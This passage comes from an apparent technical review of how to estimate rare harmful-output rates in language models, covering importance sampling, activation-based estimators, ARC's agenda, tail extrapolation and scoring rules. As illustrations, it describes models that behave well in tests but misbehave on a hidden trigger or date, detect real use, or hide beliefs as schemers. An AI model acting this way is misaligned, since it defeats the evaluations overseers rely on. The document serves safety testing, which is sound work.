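A lower bound of one in a trillion would not show that the model meets the limit of one in 10 million, because the search may have missed the common ways of causing harm. To prove that the rate is below the limit, the tester would have to find harmless replies that together make up more than 99.99999% of the probability. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 100-token reply has a probability of about one in 10^30, so the tester would need to find around 10^30 replies. This is feasible only if the model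 nearly always gives one of a few short answers, such as a standard refusal.

### When the search finds nothing

Importance sampling is one-sided in the same way, because it gives a positive estimate only when it samples an actual example of the event. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the method fails when finding such an example is intractable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated Wu and Hilton's test and found that two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, often returned zero for the rarest tokens, even though all of those tokens had true probabilities above zero.

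Search works best when it has a score to guide it. ITGIS and MHIS move toward inputs that raise the target's score, and Dorman and colleagues use a readability score. Now suppose a model misbehaves only after reading a certain 12-letter password, and partly correct guesses give no clue. A random 12-letter string matches the password about once in 10^17 tries. With no score to guide it, the search will almost certainly give an estimate of zero, even though anyone who knows the password can trigger the behaviour every time. Wu and Hilton are interested in a related danger, that a model might behave well in tests and look for signs that it is in real use.

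Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given code is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate. If every code is treated as equally likely, it is about one in 2^256. Importance sampling beat activation-based methods in Wu and Hilton's test, but they still favour work on activation-based methods because these can give an estimate without a single example of the event.

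## Can activations give the probability of an output nobody has seen?

A search can miss a dangerous input. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that checks, every time it runs, whether the year is 2032 yet. If it is, the model does something completely different from what its developers want. Otherwise, it does exactly what they want. A tester could try to trigger the different behavior by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president, and keep doing what its developers want.

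The check must still happen somewhere inside the network. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, want to estimate how often a model would take such a branch without first finding an input that triggers it. The tester needs only a distribution of inputs in which the trigger might appear, such as articles with the president's name and other details filled in at random. Suppose three neurons each respond to one detail, and the bad behaviour occurs only if all three fire. An estimator that uses the network's internal structure could detect this possibility even if the three never fire together in any sample.

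Using a model's activations could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a tiny probability. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Naive sampling would take about 10^18 runs to produce a single catastrophe, but about 3 million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. The resulting estimate is only as good as the assumption of independence, which also underlies the main activation-based method that ARC has tested on language models.

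### Fitting a curve to the activations

In activation extrapolation, a tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations or token scores, and fits a probability distribution to them. The tester then estimates the probability of a rare output as the share of the fitted distribution in the region where the model would produce that output, even if none of the samples falls there.

The simplest version Wu and Hilton tested, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target token's score falls below the top score on each input. Suppose this shortfall averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2. If it is normally distributed, the probability that it falls to zero, five standard deviations below its average, is about 3 in 10 million.

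This figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, and a setting called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. With five degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation, it gives about 7 in 10,000, over 2,000 times higher. At this distance, a sample of 65,000 inputs would show which curve is closer to the truth. Further out, there are no samples to compare with, and the ratio between the two probabilities keeps growing. Hilton reports that when ARC modelled the scores as normal, the fit to the bulk of the data did not capture the tails.

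### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, avoids choosing a curve by recombining pieces of real samples. It uses the activations in the model's last hidden layer, a vector of 512 numbers in Wu and Hilton's transformers. The model turns this vector into token scores with a single matrix multiplication, so the vector alone determines whether the target token wins. Each rival token adds one linear condition, that its score must be lower than the target's, and together these conditions mark out a region with flat sides. The method has five steps:

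1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final vectors. Wu and Hilton set n to 65,536.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their average is zero, their variance is one in every direction, and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target win. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely way for the target to appear.
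4. Split each sampled vector into a part a, which lies along that direction, and a part b, which contains everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b. The estimate is the share of these n² candidates that fall in the target's region.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a and b are single numbers and the model produces the target output when a + b is above 10. Three inputs give the pairs (6, 1), (1, 6) and (2, 2), and none of their sums reaches 10. Pairing each a with each b gives nine combinations. Only one has a sum above 10, the 6 from the first input with the 6 from the second, so the estimated probability is one in nine.

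With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of inputs Wu and Hilton ran to measure the true probabilities. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so once the program has sorted the a's, it can quickly count how many fall inside without checking every combination. Nearly all of the computation goes into running the model, and the same runs can be used for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs new runs for each one.

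The benefit is greatest when a and b contribute equally to the output. Wu and Hilton work through a case where both are independent and normally distributed. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, their formulas give these sample sizes:

| What decides the output | Samples QLD needs |
|---|---|
| a and b equally | About 32,000 |
| b counts twice as much as a | About 100,000 |
| a alone | About a billion, as in naive sampling |

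### When the two parts depend on each other

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a either +10 or −10, with equal probability, while b stays near zero. A different one in 10,000 makes b either +10 or −10, also with equal probability, while a stays near zero. The correlation between a and b is zero. If the model outputs the target only when both are +10, it never outputs the target. QLD combines a +10 from one input with a +10 from another, so it estimates the probability at (1/20,000)², or one in 400 million.

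If the same one input in 10,000 affects both parts, with each sign chosen separately, the correlation is still zero and QLD's estimate is about the same. But the true probability is one in 40,000, so the estimate is 10,000 times too low.

Wu and Hilton found signs of this problem in their own models. When they gave QLD far more samples than usual, it improved but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. They blame the independence assumption, because an unequal split between a and b would stop mattering with enough samples.

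In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates probabilities, with the largest errors for the rarest tokens. They point out that a few of a transformer's activation dimensions vary far more than the rest, and that the resulting heavy tails can remain after whitening.

### Importance sampling against activation extrapolation

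Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated the same way as the earlier figures for importance sampling.

| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | Better of the two importance sampling methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

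Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) was barely better than always guessing the same number. On Wu and Hilton's main measure of error, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) did best in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, the one-layer model with random Spanish text. Its lead over the constant guess was also smaller on the larger models than on the one-layer model. ARC adds that more advanced sampling methods, which the researchers did not try, might have done even better.

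However, all of these factors include Wu and Hilton's adjustment based on known true probabilities. Without it, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD had a lower average error than both importance sampling methods in all three models, because importance sampling so often returned zero. They had also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. A tester who cannot make the adjustment therefore has some reason to prefer QLD, at least for tokens too rare for the search to find.

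### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new method that does not recombine pieces of different samples. It builds on multilevel splitting, an established technique for rare events in physics. If an event requires a score to reach zero, we can set a series of lower levels L₁, L₂ and so on, and write

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ 0 given score ≥ last level)

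This product is exact and does not assume independence, because every factor is conditional on reaching the level before. The individual factors can also be large enough to measure. If each one is 0.4, about 23 of them multiply to one in a billion.

The new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting or GA-AMLS, applies this to activations. The score is the target token's score minus that of its best rival, so the target wins when it reaches zero. The program starts with 2,000 whitened activation vectors from real inputs and then repeats a cycle:

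1. Set the next level so that about 40% of the vectors reach it, and record the exact share.
2. Discard the others, and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 vectors again.
3. Move every vector 900 times in small random steps, so that the copies spread out. Reject any step that takes a vector below the current level.

When the level reaches zero, the product of the recorded shares is the estimate.

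The third step needs a rule for which activations are plausible, because otherwise the vectors could move to values that no real input would produce. Parulekar and Liu use a prior that gives each of the 512 coordinates a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Each proposed move combines random noise with a drift along the gradient of the prior, towards more plausible activations. The rising levels, not this gradient, push the vectors towards the target.

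Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their prior still treats the 512 coordinates as independent of one another. But this assumption is now explicit, and a researcher can replace the prior with a better one.

### Less bias, more scatter

Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, using the same three models and range of true probabilities, from one in a billion to one in 100,000. GA-AMLS's estimates were centred closer to the true values than QLD's, which were mostly too high. GA-AMLS's advantage was greatest for the rarest tokens. Which method scores better overall depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises underestimates.

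The errors of GA-AMLS varied more from token to token than those of QLD. Parulekar and Liu measured this spread in ten combinations of model and input distribution. The standard deviation of the error ranged from a factor of about 4 to about 60 for QLD, and from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000 for GA-AMLS.

Repeating the calculation would not reveal these errors, because the estimates for any one token hardly changed over five runs. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation. A tester could get almost the same answer from GA-AMLS five times and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

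The worst errors were underestimates, most often when the inputs were random hexadecimal characters. To find the cause, Parulekar and Liu varied the prior for 12 target tokens with such inputs. They counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Prior | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tails) | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the standard setting) | 1 of 12 |
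| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal distribution | 11 of 12 |

The one failure at the standard setting disappeared with a version of the prior in which extreme values in different coordinates tend to occur together. The random steps seem to have worked properly, so a mismatch between the prior and the real activations probably caused the failure.

These numbers are small, but they show how much the answer can depend on the prior, which the tester chooses before seeing any relevant data. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on more common tokens, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which naive sampling can measure. A tester of a real model could do the same, but this tuning did not prevent the large underestimates here. For inputs made of English words or Python code, the choice of prior made little difference.

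GA-AMLS is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

The artificial vectors that QLD and GA-AMLS use may also not correspond to any possible input. A model receives a string of tokens, and perhaps no string produces a vector that leads to the target output. Activation-based methods can therefore return a positive probability for an impossible output. In a safety test, this error is usually less dangerous than returning zero for a possible output, as importance sampling can, but it could lead a developer to reject a harmless model.

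### Estimates without any samples

QLD and GA-AMLS still begin by running the model on thousands of inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a simpler kind of network from its weights alone. In this network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, here usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The study uses random weights and normally distributed inputs.

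For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this to within 0.1% by naive sampling would take about two million draws.

A whole network requires approximations, because the activations stop being normally distributed after the first layer. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution of the activations with cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. It uses an exact rule for matrix multiplication and a polynomial approximation for the ReLU step. The estimate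 is the first-order cumulants of the last layer.

Wu and colleagues prove that on sufficiently wide networks, their best algorithm matches the accuracy of naive sampling with less computation, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a fairly strict accuracy target and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the best versions' squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

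They also tested small probabilities by estimating how often a neuron in the fourth hidden layer receives an input above 3. The algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples. At probabilities of around 2 in a million, its typical error was below 30%. By the formula for relative error, ordinary sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that, over 1,000 times as many. The algorithm outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

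This is far more accurate than anything the activation-based methods achieved on language models, but random networks are unusually easy. Their weights contain no hidden structure, so the higher-order cumulants stay small and the algorithm can ignore most of them. Training adds structure to the weights, and Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks and would not keep working well all the way through training.

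### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a similar method exists for every type of network. Under this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, some algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as naive sampling in the same time, without relying on sampling. The algorithm may use an explanation of the network's structure about as long as the list of weights. This explanation would be in a formal language, and ARC expects that people may be unable to understand it.

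The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it can never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network's output is always 0 or 1, and the algorithm has checked 100 inputs and got 1 every time. Naive sampling would estimate the average as 1. If a mechanistic algorithm started from an estimate of 0, and nothing in the network's structure indicated that the pattern would continue, it would count only the 100 inputs it had checked, so its estimate would stay close to 0. This makes sense for a network that behaves well on every test but badly in 2032, though it seems perverse for one that behaves the same way on untested inputs.

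ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can compress. It expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit. Developers could then train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe appeared in the training data.

ARC would get the explanation by recording each piece of the network's structure as it forms during training. Winer (2026) argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that analysing the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Studying the weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. Recording the explanation might take as much compute as the training itself, which ARC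 considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC has algorithms for random MLPs and for several mathematical problems that involve random quantities. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on a two-layer network with one trained layer. According to its blog, it has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random MLPs. The plan also requires a way to find and use structure in trained networks. Winer calls many of ARC's thoughts on this half-baked. He admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

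### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, argues in the LessWrong post *Low Probability Estimation* that good estimates of this kind may be impossible. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi does not see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there.

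This is an appeal to intuition, not a proof, and ordinary sampling can at least partly handle the example. A tester could have the model write many openings and calculate the exact probability that each continues with those five words. This would give a positive estimate even if the phrase never appeared, but the estimate would be too low if the sample missed the few kinds of story in which the phrase is likely.

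Matolcsi objects more specifically that the probability can depend on correlations in real data. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, about 8 prompts in a trillion have all three. But rude people may also be careless with the truth, and if the properties usually occur together, the probability could be close to one in 10,000. The correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the network might not reveal it.

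According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that its estimates need only be as good as what the model "knows". If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the estimator should find this in the model's weights, but otherwise it doesn't need to. Matolcsi says he tried hard to understand what "knows" means here and still can't explain it. If it means the probability that a scheming model uses in its own plans, the estimator must extract a belief that the model may try to hide. This is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he doubts that propagating distributions through a network would help solve it.

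An accurate estimate could also be useless. In an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. Any distribution of test inputs that people can write down gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk would be astronomically small too, and training to reduce it would change nothing. Hilton suggests that a tester might define the distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs with a certain property, even if nobody can produce such an input. An estimator might work with such a definition, but no existing method does.

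ARC has not published a point-by-point reply, but it recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented on a companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that ARC had "much clearer answers" to most of Matolcsi's questions in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

Winer, who says much of ARC's current thinking came after Matolcsi's posts, does address real data. He thinks it is fine for an estimator to learn about the world from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool us. In his view, only the model needs a mechanistic analysis, because training may have shaped it to look good. A tester could then measure the correlation between unkindness and untruth directly. This doesn't help much in Matolcsi's example, where each property appears only twice, and Winer concedes that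 ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

### From four layers to a deployed model

The largest language model in these experiments has four layers and 512 numbers in each activation vector. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A larger model's activations might be distributed differently, so the Student-t prior that worked fairly well for small models might not fit them.

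The gap in size may be easier to close than the methods' reliance on a single-token target. With a single token, one final vector determines whether the target scores highest, and the vectors for which it does form a region with flat sides. In a reply of 400 tokens, every token has its own final vector, which depends on all the tokens before it, and the set of harmful replies has no simple shape in the space of these vectors. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester can still define a complicated event precisely, for example by asking a second model whether some code contains bugs. But estimating the event's probability from activations would then require analysing the second model as well.

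The tests also used artificial inputs, in which each token was independent of the others. ARC notes that GLD and QLD could run unchanged on more realistic inputs, because they only need samples. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tried this. Parulekar and Liu say that the accuracy of GA-AMLS at modern scale is untested, and they advise testers to combine its estimates with checks on real inputs.

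## Can rare failure rates be extrapolated from more common ones?

To estimate how often a working chatbot's full replies will fail in rare ways, a tester can measure failures or near-failures common enough to observe, then extrapolate to rarer ones. The tester can extrapolate from a few queries to many, or from an unsafe model to a safer one.

### The largest values in a sample

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate how high a river will rise in the worst flood of a century when they have only a few decades of records.

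The central theorem of extreme value theory concerns the highest of many independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the highest value, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three patterns. The Weibull pattern applies to tails with a hard upper limit, the Fréchet pattern to heavy tails, where the largest values can far exceed the rest, and the Gumbel pattern to tails that thin out roughly exponentially. An exponential tail is easy to extend because each tenfold drop in the probability of exceeding a value raises that value by the same amount. If a river's yearly peak has such a tail, and exceeds 4 metres in one year in 10 and 5 metres in one year in 100, it should exceed 6 metres in one year in 1,000.

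This works only if future years resemble the recorded ones and the record reaches far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold. The theorem does not determine how long the record must be. A record of floods caused by rain also contains no information about what happens when a dam bursts upstream.

### From a thousand queries to half a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the theory to chatbots. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the behaviour rate for that query alone. Even when every reply in a test is harmless, some queries come closer to causing a failure than others, and their elicitation probabilities show how close. The forecast has four steps:

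1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 queries, and the line through the top ten passes through the first two rows of this table. The other rows follow from that line.

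| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | −3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | −2.63 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | −1.81 |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 | −1.41 |

The score rises by about 0.41 with each row. A deployment with 100,000 queries should therefore contain about one query with a success rate of at least 1 in 460, although the worst query in the evaluation had a success rate of about 1 in a million.

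### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, they used the probability that the chatbot would reply with one particular sentence containing the key information, because they could calculate this without sampling. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for two Claude models and the corresponding base models, then checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 other queries. To find the probability of getting the sentence at least once, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The longest forecasts therefore covered almost three orders of magnitude more queries than the evaluation set.

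The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into typical factors of error. The simpler method, included for comparison, fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 50 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
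| Probability of at least one dangerous reply | 19 | 330 |

For the second row, they used the probability of a single keyword in the sentence, which is larger.

The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The straight line underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve, so its errors were more often overestimates, which are safer.

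Errors were much smaller when the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5. But these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and many of the probabilities were large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The method also did well at forecasting how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write.

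Angell and colleagues point out that a single fixed sentence is only a proxy for harm, since a chatbot can give the same information in many ways. They used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for whole replies to 7,725 reworded questions. Estimates from 30% of these questions closely predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second group was only slightly more than twice as large and a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both groups.

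Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to billions of queries with only "slightly more extrapolation". Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set, an assumption that fails if users adapt to the model's weaknesses.

### When the tail is not a straight line

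Forecasts can be consistently too low on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest elicitation probability for replies that start with an offensive word. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

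Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from the ten highest scores, which vary between evaluation sets. With the usual plotting method, this noise tends to make the forecast too high. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the scores then climb faster than the line. The third arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, and it always biases the forecast downward.

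Checking the shape of the tail takes more data than fitting it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of chatbot replies and estimated the tail index, which is zero for Gumbel-type tails and higher for heavy ones. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The fit to the smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. That sample left 100 values in the tail, ten times as many as the forecasts by Jones and colleagues use.

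Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling creates another ambiguity. If a tester samples one reply to each query and 1% of the replies are harmful, every query may have a 1% elicitation probability, or 1% of queries may always produce harm and the rest never. Sampling one reply to each of many more queries would not distinguish these cases, even though after 500 attempts per query, 99% of the queries would have produced harm in the first case and still only 1% in the second.

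Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a version of this problem remains for any fixed number of attempts per query, except in special cases. In their examples, models attempted mathematics and programming problems 16 times each. Even with unlimited problems, such results would leave the probability of failing 1,000 times in a row uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and the set of problems. Where a forecast falls within that range depends on the curve the researcher assumes.

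### Mixing in a less safe model

Logit-path extrapolation, which two researchers introduced in May 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. It requires a second version of the tested model that fails often, such as one whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Before each token, the program blends the two models' raw token scores, also called logits, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

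blended score = (1 − w) × tested model's score + w × less safe model's score

The method samples a token from the blended scores, adds it to the reply and repeats. Setting w to 0 gives the tested model, and setting it to 1 gives the less safe one. The tester raises w in steps of 0.05 until at least half the replies are harmful, then measures the failure rate at that value and at smaller ones, stopping when no failures appear. To estimate the tested model's failure rate, the tester fits a straight line to the logarithms of the rates below 50% and extends it to w = 0.

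The developers tried this on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. They selected requests that the model had refused all 100 times, and tried to separate those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never would. Logit-path extrapolation separated them as well as naive sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling did.

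The claimed 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests. Rankings were scored by how often a request from the first group got a higher estimate than one from the second, so estimates that were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew directly from the less safe model, without the blending that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable.

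In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may break in other settings. Blending shifts the log-odds between any two possible next tokens in a straight line, but they note that this does not generally make the failure rate of whole replies follow one.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured the accuracy of the estimated rates for insecure code written by Qwen3-8B. They made less safe blends of the model by reversing and then exaggerating the effect of security training. Fitting a line through the failure rates of four blends gave estimates that were typically off by a factor of 2.1. Their own method, ALE, measures failures at one blend and calculates the slope from the token probabilities of those failures. With the same number of labelled replies, its estimates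 were typically off by a factor of 1.35. They were within a factor of three for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000.

### A small change of slope

An error in the slope has a larger effect the farther the tested model is from the measurements. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 replies at w = 0.5 and another 1,000 at w = 0.4. The table shows two lines that agree at the first point.

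| Weight of the less safe model | Rate falls tenfold per 0.1 | Slope 20% steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 160 |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

At w = 0.4, the tester would expect ten failures on the first line and about six on the second. If the first line is correct, the tester still has about a 13% chance of seeing six or fewer. Chance variation in a handful of replies can therefore change the forecast from one in a million to one in 10 million.

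More replies would reduce this error, but they would not show whether the line stays straight between 0.4 and 0. Reichherzer and colleagues also found that measuring too close to the less safe model can make the estimate too high, because the rate levels off as it nears 100% and the slope there is too shallow. In one task where 68% of replies at the chosen blend failed, ALE would have overestimated two rates by factors of 11 and 71. They added a rule that withholds an estimate when more than half the replies fail.

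### A failure that leaves no trace

Suppose the tested model in the example also fails in a second way, once in 10,000 replies, and that blending does not make this failure more common. The tester would expect 100.1 failures instead of 100 at w = 0.5, and 10.1 instead of 10 at w = 0.4. This difference would be too small to detect, so the forecast would still be one in a million, about 100 times too low.

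Something similar happened in a task where Qwen3-8B had to write a function that reads a data file. Security training had taught the model to use a safe loading command. Reichherzer and colleagues found that every failing program they counted after training used that command and failed the benchmark's security test only because it did not handle a certain error. Hardly any of these programs appeared among the failures of the less safe blend. ALE's estimate was too low by a factor of eight for one stage of training. It was only 14% too low for an earlier stage, but that looks like luck, since none of the failing programs from that stage had appeared in the blend.

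A rare trigger makes the forecasts of Jones and colleagues fail in the same way. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one query in 100,000 and always makes the chatbot misbehave. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of not containing it. The ten highest scores could then lie on the same straight line as before, forecasting a worst elicitation probability of about 1 in 460 for 100,000 queries. But those 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of containing the phrase at least once, which would make the actual worst elicitation probability 1. Logit-path extrapolation would also miss the trigger if the tester's prompts didn't contain the phrase.

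Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict rare failures if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model instead, until the forecast from a small set of queries matches the worst results in a larger set. They tested this on a model that had to keep a password secret, using a rare kind of attack that small evaluation sets usually missed. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold for new passwords and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training data included the rare attacks, so the test does not show that the method would work for an undiscovered trigger.

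## How can an estimate of one in a million be checked?

Checking an estimate requires something to compare it with and a way to measure the difference. For tiny probabilities, the choice of measure can change which of two methods looks better.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability against what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Log loss and squared error are proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives absolute error as an example of an improper rule. Absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a risk is one in a million, reporting that figure gives an average error of about two in a million, while reporting zero gives one in a million. A developer who trained a predictor on absolute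 error would therefore teach it to report zero for every unlikely harm.

On a benchmark, the tester knows the true probability p and can compare an estimate q with it directly. Three common measures are:

- squared error: (p − q)²
- log-space error: (log₁₀ p − log₁₀ q)²
- Itakura–Saito loss: p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

For a true probability of one in a million, they give these results:

| Measure | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Zero |
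|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.1 × 10^−13 | 8.1 × 10^−11 | 10^−12 |
| Log-space error | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |

Squared error penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate, and it hardly distinguishes a tenfold underestimate from an estimate of zero. The other two measures depend only on the ratio between p and q, so a tenfold error receives the same penalty even at one in a billion. But neither works for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns.

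Wu and Hilton chose Itakura–Saito loss as their main measure partly because it is proper, while log-space error is not. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The overall probability of harm is then about 5 in a million, and estimating this value minimizes the average Itakura–Saito loss. An estimate of one in 10 million minimizes the average log-space error, but it is 50 times too low.

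### A loss with an adjustable penalty

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

SPB(p, q) = ∫ (t − p) ÷ (t + s)^a dt, from t = p to t = q

The integral adds up a penalty at every point t between the truth and the estimate. This penalty grows with the distance from the truth, and dividing by (t + s)^a makes it larger near zero, which penalises underestimates more heavily. The exponent a controls the strength of this effect, and the small shift s keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With s = 0 and a = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss.

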